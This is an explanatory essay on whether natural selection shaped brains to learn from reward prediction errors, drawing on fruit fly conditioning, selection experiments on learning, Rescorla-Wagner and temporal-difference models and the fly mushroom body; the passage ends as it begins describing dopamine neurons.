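# Did Natural Selection Build Brains to Predict Pleasure and Pain? The Prediction-Error Hypothesis, the Fruit Fly Evidence and Artificial Learning Systems

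## What does the hypothesis claim?

According to the prediction-error hypothesis, natural selection tuned brains to predict good and bad outcomes, and animals learn by shrinking the gap between what they predicted and what happened. The idea grew out of Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs in the early twentieth century. Two American psychologists, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, put it into an equation in 1972, and computer scientists later used related equations in machines that learn from reward. Much of the recent evidence comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, because researchers can record from or switch on particular types of neuron in its brain.

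In the standard fly experiment, about a hundred flies sit in a tube whose walls are a copper grid that can carry current. A smell drifts through for a minute while the flies receive twelve electric shocks. A second smell then drifts through without shocks. Afterwards the experimenter moves the flies to the junction of a T-shaped maze, with one smell in each arm, and most of them avoid the smell that came with the shocks. Many laboratories use this procedure, according to *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila* (Okray and Waddell, 2025). It goes back to *Classical conditioning and retention in normal and mutant Drosophila melanogaster* (Tully and Quinn, 1985), in which typically 95% of trained flies avoided the smell paired with shocks. When the shocks came just before the smell, the flies learned nothing.

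That last result is a reason to call what the flies learn a "prediction", since a smell that comes after the shock gives no warning of it. The smell is the *cue* and the shock is the *outcome* (psychologists write "conditioned stimulus" and "unconditioned stimulus"). The shock is also a *reinforcer*, an event that changes later behaviour towards whatever preceded it. The *prediction* is whatever now links smell to shock in the fly's brain, so that the smell alone changes where the fly goes. The *prediction error* is the difference between what the fly predicted and what happened. It is large at the first shock and small once the fly has learned to predict the shock from the smell. None of these terms implies that a fly feels pain or consciously expects anything.

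But the maze result does not show that flies compute an error, because they would choose the same arm if a connection simply grew stronger whenever smell and shock occurred together.

### Four claims in one sentence

The hypothesis packs together four claims that could each be true or false without the others:

1. Natural selection favoured brains that predict.
2. What brains predict is chiefly good and bad outcomes.
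3. Learning works by reducing prediction error.
4. The whole mapping from the senses to behaviour minimises prediction error.

The claim that selection favoured prediction is the easiest of these to believe. In a much-studied experiment, a rabbit hears a tone and then receives a puff of air in the eye. After some trials it starts to close its inner eyelid before the puff, with the lid fully shut at about the moment the air arrives. Closing too early blocks some of the rabbit's vision and closing too late gives little protection, so an accurate forecast is useful. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning from reward, attribute the spread of this ability across the animal kingdom to its usefulness. The benefit depends on the rabbit closing its eyelid in time as well as on the forecast. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*,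 similarly defines intelligence in a way that counts predicting accurately and gaining from the prediction as two abilities.

A brain could be an excellent predictor and still mostly predict things that are neither good nor bad, such as where a moving edge will be a moment from now. It could also predict harm well without correcting errors, for example by counting how often shock had followed each smell and basing its predictions on those counts.

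The claim about the whole path from the senses to behaviour is by far the strongest, and it does not follow from the claim about learning. Suppose a smell always brings shock and a fly has learned this perfectly. The fly's *reinforcement prediction error*, the reward or punishment it receives minus the reward or punishment it predicted, is then zero. If reducing that error were all that governed behaviour, the fly would have no reason to leave, so something else must make it avoid the shock. Models of fly learning usually build this in as a separate step. In Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, the simulated fly learns by minimising the squared difference between predicted and received reinforcement, then chooses among cues by comparing the predictions. The paper explicitly assumes that the learning circuit's only objective is accurate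 prediction. Defenders of the stronger claim answer, using the free energy principle, that an animal also predicts its own bodily state, so injury itself produces error.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The claim about learning has an exact form:

change in V = a(R − V)

Here V is the outcome the cue predicts, R is the outcome that follows, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error the animal corrects each time. In this example, a = 0.3, a shock counts as R = 1 (its size, ignoring for now that it is bad), and the cue is a smell that predicts nothing at first. The experimenter pairs the smell with a shock three times, then leaves the shock out.

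| Trial | Predicted (V) | Received (R) | Error (R − V) | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.657 |
| 4, no shock | 0.657 | 0 | −0.657 | 0.46 |

The rule reduces prediction error in a literal sense. If the squared error, (R − V)², measures how wrong the prediction is, its slope with respect to V is −2(R − V). The squared error therefore falls fastest when V moves in proportion to R − V, as it does under the rule. Gershman, in *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, derives the rule this way, as gradient descent on the squared error. An animal can follow the rule without representing the goal of reducing that error.

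The hypothesis implies that learning slows as the outcome becomes less surprising. In the table, the first shock raises the prediction by 0.3 and the third by only 0.147, and after ten shocks the prediction is 0.972, with almost nothing left to learn. Tully and Quinn found that fly learning levelled off within a single training session, but this is weak support, because any process with a ceiling levels off. In *Beyond prediction error*, a survey of models whose learning rules have no error term, Webb (2024) notes that modellers get the same curve by assuming that connections between neurons saturate.

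The fourth row shows *extinction*, learning that a cue no longer brings its outcome. Under the rule, each omitted shock removes 30% of the remaining prediction, which shrinks toward zero. Flies fit this only roughly. In the first fly experiments of this kind, Quinn, Harris and Benzer (1974), in *Conditioned behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, reported that retraining could extinguish the avoidance, whereas Tully and Quinn found it very resistant to extinction. Okray and Waddell describe work in which flies that met the trained smell again without its outcome formed a second memory of opposite value, which competed with the original but did not erase it. A single number that shrinks to zero cannot capture this, but a prediction made of two stores, one for good and one for bad, might. Bennett and colleagues treat the prediction as the difference between two such stores.

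The third consequence is *blocking*, the failure to learn about a new cue when a cue presented with it already predicts the outcome. Rescorla and Wagner designed their rule mainly to explain it. When two cues occur together, the rule adds their predictions and corrects both by the shared error. Suppose a rabbit has had ten trials of tone and air puff, so that the tone's prediction is 0.972. A light is then added to the tone, and the same puff follows. The error is only 0.028, so the light gains less than 0.01 on that trial and ends near 0.014 even after long training. Without the earlier training on the tone, the light would end at 0.5 after the same number of pairings with the puff, because the two cues would share the learning. Real rabbits behave much as the rule predicts, with few or no eyelid closures to the light alone. This result seriously weakened the older view that learning needs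 only two events close together in time.

*Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* recounts how the psychologist Leon Kamin found blocking in rats and argued that learning requires surprise. The effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. Maes and colleagues reported fifteen failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, argues that they tested a distorted version of it and, among other flaws, relied on a single control procedure. Even if that criticism is right, blocking evidently depends on experimental details that the equation leaves out. The evidence for blocking in insects is even thinner.

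An odder result also supports the rule. If two cues each predict 1 after separate training and then appear together with the usual single outcome, the joint prediction is 2 and the error is −1. With a = 0.3, each cue's prediction drops to 0.7 after one trial. Animals do respond less to each cue after this extra training, which is hard to explain by simple strengthening because they have received more reinforcement.

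Gershman also describes findings that the rule doesn't predict. An animal that meets a cue several times with no outcome later learns about that cue more slowly, but under the rule those early meetings produce zero error and so change nothing. This may be weaker evidence against the rule in flies, since Okray and Waddell report that pre-exposed flies do learn the new association and are only temporarily unable to express it. The rule also allows learning only about cues that are present, but animals sometimes change their response to an absent one. If a tone and light together are followed by the puff, and later the tone alone is, responses to the light weaken.

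### Adding time

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as one indivisible event. It has no place for the order of events within the trial, or for a cue that predicts another cue. The *temporal-difference error*, which comes from the computer science of reinforcement learning, fills that gap:

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

V now stands for the total future reward predicted from the present moment, and r is the reward that arrives in the step to the next moment. The discount g, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. It can be read as the chance of surviving to the next moment, which gives an animal a reason to discount. With g = 0, only immediate reward matters and the formula becomes the Rescorla-Wagner error.

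Suppose a hungry fly has learned that a smell brings sugar worth 1, and that g = 0.9. The smell arrives without warning, so the prediction beforehand is 0. When the smell appears, d = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When the sugar follows, d = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the sugar doesn't come, d = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The error has moved from the reward to the cue, and a missing reward makes the error negative when the reward was due. Neuroscientists looked for this pattern in the brains of monkeys.

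The formula also explains how a cue can gain value without being paired with a reward. Pavlov described an experiment in which a dog first learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. The dog then saw a black square followed by the metronome, with no food. After ten such trials it salivated at the square. Under Rescorla-Wagner, the square should gain no value, because it predicts no food and none arrives. Under the temporal-difference formula, the square gains value because the metronome raises the expectation of food, which produces a positive error. The metronome loses value because food no longer follows it, so the square's gain eventually fades, as it does in animals.

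The temporal-difference model also predicted an effect that nobody had observed when the model appeared. If the added cue in a blocking experiment starts before the trained one, blocking should fail and the trained cue should lose strength as the added cue gains it. Sutton and Barto recount that Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed this in rabbits in 1987.

### Three kinds of error

People who write that the brain "minimises prediction error" can mean quite different quantities.

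A reinforcement prediction error is how much better or worse an outcome was than expected, and it can be written as a single signed number. For example, a fly that expected a shock and received none has such an error.

A *sensory prediction error* is the difference between the sensory input a system predicted and the input it received. A fly that turns left should see the scene slide to the right. If a gust makes the scene slide in another direction, the fly has a sensory prediction error, even if nothing good or bad has happened to it.

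In *supervised learning*, a teacher supplies the right answer, and the output error is the difference between the system's output and that answer. An image classifier that labels a photograph of a cat "dog" has to lower its score for "dog" and raise its score for "cat", so the error has a separate entry for every possible label. Steve Byrnes points out in *Dopamine supervised learning in mammals and fruit flies* that if dopamine neurons delivered a supervised signal, a brain would need at least one of them for each dimension of the output.

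Sutton and Barto observe that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is essentially the Widrow-Hoff rule, a supervised method that engineers use to fit curves, and that its target need not be rewarding or punishing. An animal could use the same equation to predict that a light will follow a tone. Good evidence for the equation is therefore evidence about how animals learn, but it does not settle whether they chiefly predict good and bad outcomes.

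### Two timescales

A fly's prediction errors change connections in its brain over minutes, and those changes are lost when it dies. Natural selection works over generations, through differences in survival and reproduction, and does not make predictions or correct errors. It can, however, shape the brain's learning machinery and determine which events act as reinforcers in the first place. Sutton and Barto call reinforcement *primary* when evolution has built its rewarding or punishing quality into the animal. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, extends this idea to the rest of the brain. It proposes that evolution supplied many specific cost functions (measures of how badly a system is doing), which then train the brain during life.

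In the maze experiment, the fly has an innate aversion to shock and learns in the tube to associate shock with a particular smell. Natural selection could in principle have made the aversion to the smell innate too, without any learning or prediction error.

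## Why would natural selection favour brains that predict reward and harm?

Selection can also make an aversion inborn, so an evolutionary argument for predictive brains has to show more than that avoiding danger is useful. The usual argument has four premises. Events such as finding food or getting hurt affect how many offspring an animal leaves. Cues in the animal's surroundings tend to come before these events. An animal that acts on the cue does better than one that waits for the event. Animals differ in how well they use cues, and their offspring inherit the difference. If all four premises are true, animals that anticipate good and bad events should become more common over the generations.

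### How well do the premises hold?

Food and injury clearly affect reproduction, but it is harder to establish how much an animal gains by learning about them. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, a review of selection experiments on fruit flies, Kawecki acknowledges that biologists have rarely measured this gain in the wild. They mostly infer it from cases where it seems obvious, such as a predator that learns to avoid toxic prey.

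Flies can also use learned smells to find food outside the laboratory tube. Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013), in *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, let flies taste apple-flavoured and orange-flavoured food, one palatable and the other not, and then released them in a large greenhouse with scented traps. Flies that had tasted palatable apple and unpalatable orange were more likely to go to the smell of apple than flies with the opposite experience. But the experimenters had made the smells reliable, so the result doesn't show how often smells predict food quality in an orchard.

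Some cues are better guides to reward and harm than others, and animals seem to have evolved to learn more readily from the better ones. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learn to avoid a sweet drink if sickness follows it, but not if a shock to the feet does. Rats are also slow to connect sickness with a light or a sound. The usual explanation, which *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* repeats, is that in nature taste is a much better guide to illness than sights or sounds are.

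Animals can benefit from acting early without having learned to do so. Many birds start courting when the days lengthen at the end of winter, and others migrate when the days shorten, before the cold arrives. Kawecki points out that these responses evolved through selection over many generations. The birds anticipate the season, as the rabbit in the eyeblink experiment anticipates the puff of air, but they don't need to learn from earlier prediction errors.

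*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) reports crosses between twelve inbred lines of flies from a natural population, in every combination. The crosses showed substantial additive genetic variation in learning ability, the kind of variation that makes offspring resemble their parents and that selection can act on.

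The premises support some kind of anticipation, but whether natural selection favours inherited or learned predictions depends on how the animal's environment changes.

### When does learning beat a fixed response?

David Stephens, a behavioural ecologist, argued in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991) that the value of learning depends on how quickly the environment changes, not only on whether it does. Experience is useless if the world has changed again by the time the animal uses it. Learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay fairly steady within a lifetime.

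A simplified version of the model makes the reasoning clear. Suppose a fly can lay its eggs on orange or pineapple, and only one of them is any good at a given time. Let f be the share of generations in which orange is the good one, and suppose this is at least half. A fly with an inborn preference for orange is right with probability f. A learner tries both fruits and then lays on whichever was better. Let w be the chance that the better fruit is still the better one when the fly lays, and let c be the cost of learning, including the time spent sampling and the energy that the brain uses. Learning wins when

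w − c > f

| Environment | f | w | Inborn preference | Learner, with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fruit changes between generations but rarely within a life | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Orange is almost always the good fruit | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Good fruit changes at random from hour to hour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The learner does better only in the first environment. In the second, it spends effort discovering something its genes could have supplied, and in the third, it spends effort on information that is already out of date.

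Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, studied the same trade-off in a more realistic model, in which foragers move between patches of food and decide when to leave each one. They compared learners with foragers that followed inherited leaving rules and with foragers that had perfect information without any effort. The difference in performance between the last two groups is the most that learning could add, so even a very good learner has little to gain in a habitat where that difference is small.

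Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) write in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that theorists broadly agree that the predictability and timescale of change matter, but mean different things by "change", and that few have been able to test the idea directly. Fruit flies make a test possible because a generation can take as little as two weeks. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), Dunlap-Lehtilä, whose adviser was Stephens, bred flies for 30 generations under conditions that differed in how fixed the best action was (roughly f) and how reliable a fly's experience was (roughly w). The combination of the two determined whether the flies evolved learning or an unlearned response.

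She then varied the reliability of smells and colours separately for 40 generations. Where smells were the reliable guide, flies evolved to learn better about smells than about colours, and where colours were reliable, the reverse happened. This is probably the closest anyone has come to watching something like the rats' bias towards taste evolve. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of inborn predispositions, treats it as support for the idea that the reliability of associations in a species' past shapes what its members learn easily. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown, according to *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page on its website Cognition on the Wing.

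### Breeding flies that learn better

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes a selection experiment on fly learning that began with 2,000 flies from Basel. Mery and Kawecki kept eight experimental and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation. The flies laid eggs in the dark for nine hours, choosing between a dish of orange jelly and a dish of pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one dish contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies and has no smell, and they laid only about 2% of their eggs there. Mery then gave them dishes of both jellies without quinine for three hours, and fresh ones for another three. He bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the final period on the fruit that had not contained quinine. The quinine was in the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in the orange in even-numbered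 ones. The controls went through the same routine without quinine.

Because the fruits alternated, an inborn preference could not help for long. A strain that always put 90% of its eggs on orange would contribute 0.9 of its eggs in one generation and 0.1 in the next, for a product of 0.09 over the two generations. A strain with no preference would contribute 0.5 each time, for a product of 0.25. A fly could do better only by remembering which fruit had been bitter.

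At the start, neither group showed detectable learning in this task. From about generation 15, the experimental flies reliably laid more eggs on the correct fruit than the controls did, and by generation 23 Mery estimated their fitness advantage at 15%. Without quinine, both groups had the same preference for orange, so the experimental flies had not simply evolved a taste for one fruit. They reacted to quinine as strongly as before. They also did better than the controls on apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment.

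The experimental flies had come to learn faster and remember longer than the controls. A single 45-minute exposure to a bitter fruit shifted their choices, while the controls needed three or five exposures, depending on the fruit. After training the two groups to the same level, Mery found that the experimental flies still avoided the fruit three hours later, while the controls had lost the effect of the training within two hours.

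With enough training, the controls caught up completely. In Rescorla-Wagner terms, selection seems to have raised the learning rate a without changing the size of the reinforcer R. But a rule without an error term could also produce the same curves. The experiment is good evidence that learning ability can evolve, but it provides almost no evidence about whether flies learn from prediction errors.

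The improvement was fairly general. The selected flies' ancestors had chosen where to lay eggs by taste and smell, and had never been shaken. Yet when a later test paired a smell with bouts of violent shaking, the selected flies learned to avoid the smell better than controls and remembered it better a day later. Mery also mentions unpublished tests in which the selected flies learned better when the reinforcer was sugar, which suggests that the benefit wasn't limited to learning about harm.

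*Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that four lines of a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, also became better at learning within ten generations. Only females that chose the colour on which they had earlier found hosts could breed. Mery's procedure was a stricter test, because his flies could also have gained by laying more eggs overall, and better learners would have lost out if learning had made them lay too few eggs.

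Not every attempt to breed flies that learn better has worked. Kawecki reports that he and a colleague failed to breed flies that were better at avoiding a smell they had encountered together with mechanical shock. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* describes another failure, in which selection changed how the flies climbed instead. These failures are a reason not to treat "learning ability" as one trait that always responds to selection.

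#### The costs of learning

Flies can evolve to learn much better in a few dozen generations. One possible reason wild flies hadn't already done so is that better learning comes with a disadvantage when food is scarce. Mery put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain. When food was plentiful, selected and control flies did equally well. When it was scarce, controls made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies about 55% in theirs. The disadvantage remained when he crossed the selected populations with one another to check for inbreeding. Larvae have this disadvantage even if they never go on to learn anything.

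Mery also found that flies laid fewer eggs when they had to learn something every day. Females bred for better learning lived 15% less long than controls, and males 10% less. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young. Kawecki doubts that the shorter life matters much in nature, where few flies reach old age, and thinks that the poorer performance of hungry larvae matters much more.

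#### Learning where nothing changes

One result in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) doesn't fit the simple model. Mery and Kawecki bred flies in a constant environment, where the right choice in every generation was orange for some populations and pineapple for others. With f = 1, the inequality above predicts that selection should favour an inborn preference over learning, but the flies' learning ability improved. A plausible reason is that the inborn preference was far from perfect when the experiment began, so learning could still help while the preference was evolving.

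The opportunity to learn also slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange and sped up the evolution of one for pineapple. Kawecki tentatively suggests that this happened because the flies already preferred orange, laying about 57% of their eggs there. On this explanation, when orange was the better choice, experience brought most flies to a similar level of preference for it, which hid the genetic differences between them. When pineapple was the better choice, flies with a strong inborn preference for orange hardly tried pineapple and so never learned that it was better. Flies with a weaker preference for orange did learn this, so learning exaggerated the genetic differences and gave selection more variation to act on. The idea that learning can speed up genetic change is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

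### Biased predictions or cautious thresholds?

Mery and Kawecki counted eggs in all these experiments. A fly that remembered perfectly which fruit had been bitter but still laid its eggs there would have left no descendants. Selection acts on what animals do and what happens as a result, so an accurate prediction has value only through the behaviour it changes.

Predicting harm matters when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a feeding animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away loses it 1 unit of food and energy, and being caught by a predator is 100 times as bad. If p is the chance that the rustle is a predator, staying loses 100p units on average, so the animal should run whenever p is above 1%. If p is 5%, an animal that always runs loses 1 unit per rustle, although it runs for nothing 19 times out of 20. An animal that acts on the most likely explanation, the wind,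 is right 19 times out of 20 but loses 5 units per rustle on average. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse made a similar calculation about panic in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). He called the general point the smoke detector principle, since people accept many false alarms from a smoke detector to be warned of every fire.

Selection can favour animals that run from unlikely dangers without favouring animals that overestimate those dangers. An animal that correctly estimates a risk at 5% and runs at anything above 1% could behave the same way as one that puts the risk at 60% and runs at anything above 50%. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson argued in *The subtleties of error management* (2010) that biased behaviour need not come from biased beliefs.

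The two designs lead to different behaviour if the animal uses one estimate for several decisions. Suppose the animal is now starving, so running away from food means a loss of 10 and is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. It should stay at a risk of 5% and run at a risk of 15%. An animal with accurate estimates can do this by raising its threshold. An animal that multiplies every risk by 50 treats any true risk of 2% or more as certain, so it cannot tell 5% from 15%. This seems a good reason to expect accurate predictions where they have many uses. A bias does not cause this problem in a circuit that triggers only one response, if the loss from responding is always the same.

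An animal can also be cautious without a bias or a special threshold if it predicts how bad things will be rather than whether a predator is there. If being caught counts as R = 100 and a false alarm as R = 0, the correct prediction for a rustle with a 5% risk of being caught is 5. The animal can compare that directly with what it would lose by running. The prediction already reflects how much worse being caught is than a false alarm, because that difference is included in the size of the reinforcer, R.

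Learning this prediction by error correction is harder. Take a learning rate of 0.3, and suppose that the animal survives an attack and can tell from a safe distance whether later rustles were predators. One attack raises the prediction from 0 to 30. Ten harmless rustles bring it down to about 0.85, and the animal stops running, even though at a 5% risk attacks come 20 rustles apart on average. It would do better to unlearn danger more slowly than it learns it, which amounts to a bias after all. This could explain the persistent avoidance that Tully and Quinn saw in their flies, though there are other possible explanations.

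A bigger problem is that an animal that gets caught may die and learn nothing. Learning from personal experience is also slow when a danger is rare. If predators cause 1% of rustles, an animal has a 37% chance of hearing a hundred rustles without meeting a predator. Inborn wariness avoids these problems, and learning from others partly avoids them too. In simulations reported in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (*PLOS ONE*), a strategy that combined learning from parents with watching others did best when the environment was both dangerous and changeable.

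Learning quickly can matter more than learning precisely, even when all mistakes are equally harmful. Many animals generalise: after learning that one thing is bad, they also avoid similar things, some of which are harmless. Biologists once argued that learning rules can succeed in evolution only if they lead animals to an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rival strategy can displace once it is common. Generalisation can't do this in the standard game models, yet it is widespread among animals. In *Evolving to Generalize*, O'Connor (2015) argues that the earlier analyses were mistaken because a fast, slightly inaccurate rule can do better than a slow, exact one.

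### Why predict good and bad outcomes in particular?

An animal cannot learn from its reproductive success, because the result arrives too late. A fly that lays eggs on the wrong fruit never finds out how many survive, but it can taste the fruit immediately. Over many generations, selection has favoured flies whose nervous systems respond to sweetness in one way and to bitterness or shock in another. This inherited response, or *evaluator*, serves as a quick proxy for fitness. Learning then attaches the same response to cues that came before the taste or shock. With only a handful of inherited evaluators, a fly can learn which smells predict reward or harm, including smells its ancestors never met. This account does not establish whether sugar also feels good to the fly.

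Mery's experiment shows how indirect the link between taste and reproductive success can be. The dose of bitter quinine he used did not reduce the number of eggs the flies laid. Bitterness signalled reproductive failure only because he chose which eggs to breed from, and the flies learned because they had inherited a dislike of it.

Predicting reward or harm helps an animal decide what to do. A forecast of harm gives it a reason to leave, whereas knowing that a bell follows a light doesn't by itself guide its behaviour. If it predicts reward and harm on a single scale, it can also weigh a little sugar against a small risk of shock. These are arguments that animals need such predictions, but they don't show that brains predict little else. An animal that knew which smell led to which place could evaluate those places later, when it was hungry or frightened.

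#### Simulations of evolved rewards

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman tested whether evaluators could evolve from scratch. Their simulated agents lived among plants they could eat and carnivores that could eat them. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The first, the evaluator, turned the agent's sensations into a single number for how good its situation was, and stayed fixed for life. The second chose actions and changed as the agent learned to raise that number. Agents that collected enough energy reproduced, passing on randomly altered copies of the networks they had inherited, and Ackley and Littman set no other goal.

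Populations that could both evolve and learn were more likely to last until the end of the simulation than populations that could do only one. The evaluators were thus useful enough to evolve without anybody specifying what should count as good. Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population for much longer. Its inherited behaviour became so effective that the evaluators could deteriorate without much immediate harm to the agents, which the researchers called shielding. The population eventually died out.

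In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Yael Niv, Daphna Joel and colleagues fixed what counted as a reward and let the learning rule evolve. Simulated bees foraged for nectar over fields of blue and yellow flowers. A genetic algorithm copied the bees that collected the most, making small random changes. The bees evolved rules that adapted quickly when the two colours swapped nectar values.

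The simulated bees also evolved an aversion to risk. Given a choice between flowers that always held the same amount of nectar and flowers that varied around the same average, they preferred the steady ones, as real bees often do. This happened even when they had evolved in a world without risk. Niv and colleagues traced the preference to the learning rule, and an example using the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a high learning rate shows how it can arise. Suppose steady flowers always give 0.5, variable ones give 1 or 0 equally often, and a = 0.8. A bee that predicts 0.5 for both and then lands on an empty variable flower lowers its prediction for that colour to 0.1. It moves to the steady flowers and, unless it happens to try the variable ones again, never discovers that 0.1 is too low. The most successful foragers therefore ended up with predictions that were wrong in a consistent direction,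 which shows that selecting for results does not guarantee accuracy.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked what an animal's reward should be if its designer cared only about fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), they ran a computer search over many possible rewards to find those that gave learners the highest fitness. In one simulated world, food and water were in different places, and the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. Although fitness depended only on hunger, agents did better when their reward also took thirst into account. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but it allowed a thirsty agent to eat, and a learner with a short life might otherwise take too long to discover this.

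This is a good explanation of why animals should have many evaluators, including some only distantly connected to offspring. But all three simulations had small worlds, and the researchers chose what could vary. Ackley and Littman gave every agent a fixed evaluator and a separate learning network. Niv and colleagues evolved the details of a learning rule within a model of the bee brain that already included a reward signal. The results show that evolved evaluators and error-like learning rules can work, but not how often selection would have produced a different arrangement.

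#### When the stand-in fails

An evaluator is useful only as long as its output tracks fitness. The sugar arabinose tastes sweet to flies but gives them no energy. Christopher Burke and Scott Waddell, in *Remembering nutrient quality of sugar in Drosophila* (2011), trained hungry flies with a smell and arabinose. The flies learned to approach the smell, even though the sugar had no nutritional value. But this memory faded much faster than one formed with nourishing sugar, and adding a tasteless sugar that flies can digest made it last. So flies seem to have at least two evaluators for sugar, a quick one for sweetness and a slower one for nourishment, and the slower one limits the effect of the quick one's errors.

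### Did prediction grow out of simple reflexes?

The argument so far assumes that selection added prediction to animals that already reacted to events. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, in *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and Active Inference*, propose that prediction was present very early, in the loops that keep a body within safe limits. They start with a circuit that controls body temperature. It compares a fixed expectation of 37 degrees with the signal from heat sensors. If the two differ, it triggers a response that brings the temperature back, such as widening the blood vessels. In their simulation, the circuit's estimate of body temperature stays too close to 37 degrees when the body heats up, but this does no harm because the circuit can control temperature without an exact estimate.

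Pezzulo and colleagues describe four ways evolution could elaborate a simple circuit. It could add a second sense, so that the light of sunrise triggers cooling before the body warms. It could duplicate a loop and adapt the copies to different behaviours, such as approaching and escaping. It could stack loops in a hierarchy, with higher ones tracking things that unfold over larger scales. It could also extend the brain's predictions further into the future, which allows planning. They suggest matching these designs to the anatomy and habitats of living animals, which would make the proposal testable.

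The sketch is attractive because each step is small and useful by itself, as gradual evolution requires. But it uses the word "prediction" for two different things. The expectation of 37 degrees is closer to a target, and it stays the same however often the sensor readings differ from it. That circuit works like a thermostat, which can be described without mentioning prediction. The system forecasts an event that hasn't happened only when sunrise triggers cooling, and even then the connection between light and heat could be inborn rather than learned. The errors in these loops are also sensory prediction errors, so even if the account is right, it doesn't explain why animals would evolve to learn from errors about reward and punishment.

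The opposing view is that animals can manage very well with simpler mechanisms. Staddon writes in *Adaptive Behavior and Learning* that an animal "need only avoid bad things and approach good ones", if inborn signals mark which is which. He thinks stimulus-response mechanisms with some sensitivity to rates of change are enough for a wide range of behaviour. For example, an animal that changes direction when the smell of food weakens and keeps going when it strengthens will tend to find the food without predicting where it is.

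Such circuits use little energy, which counts heavily in their favour. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and Kawecki puts the figure at up to 50% for infants. Seoane (2020), in *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, treats the survival of any neural circuit as a balance between the resources it uses and what it contributes. He also notes that in most species small clusters of nerve cells still handle fast reflexes, even where larger brain structures have taken over other kinds of movement. The newer structures largely work by controlling the older ones.

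This suggests that prediction is worth the extra resources for some jobs but not others. Body temperature usually rises slowly enough for the body to correct it after the fact, as a thermostat does, but to protect the eye, a rabbit's eyelid must start closing before a puff of air arrives. Reflexes can also contain predictions. A fly jumps away from a dark shape that grows rapidly in its field of view without any training, because over evolutionary time such shapes have usually been about to hit something. The fly needs to learn only when the warning signs differ from those its ancestors met.

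## How does a fruit fly learn that a smell predicts sugar or shock?

Natural selection is unlikely to have prepared flies for a smell that comes with an electric shock, so they have to learn during their lives that the two go together. They do this mainly in the *mushroom body*, a structure on each side of the insect brain. Biologists have mapped its wiring with electron microscopes and can switch many of its neurons on or off, so they know a good deal about where signals for the smell and the shock meet and which connections change as the fly learns.

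### How the brain represents a smell

Smells excite receptor neurons on the fly's head, and about 150 *projection neurons* carry the signals to the mushroom body. There they reach the *Kenyon cells*, about 2,000 on each side of the brain. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) reports that each Kenyon cell receives input from six projection neurons on average, and that several of them must be active together before it fires. The Kenyon cells also excite a large neuron that inhibits all of them. As a result, only about 5–10% of Kenyon cells respond to any one smell.

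This sparseness helps keep memories of different smells separate. If each smell activated a random 100 of the 2,000 cells, two smells would share only about five cells, and the fly could learn about one while barely changing its response to the other. Similar smells excite more of the same cells, so some of what a fly learns about one carries over to the other. The mushroom body also handles vision, and about 8% of Kenyon cells receive mostly visual input.

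### Where smell meets reward and punishment

The long fibres of the Kenyon cells run side by side through the *lobes* of the mushroom body, which are divided into zones called *compartments*. In each compartment, the Kenyon cells connect to a few *output neurons*, which push the fly to approach or avoid a smell, and a particular set of *dopamine neurons* releases dopamine onto those connections.

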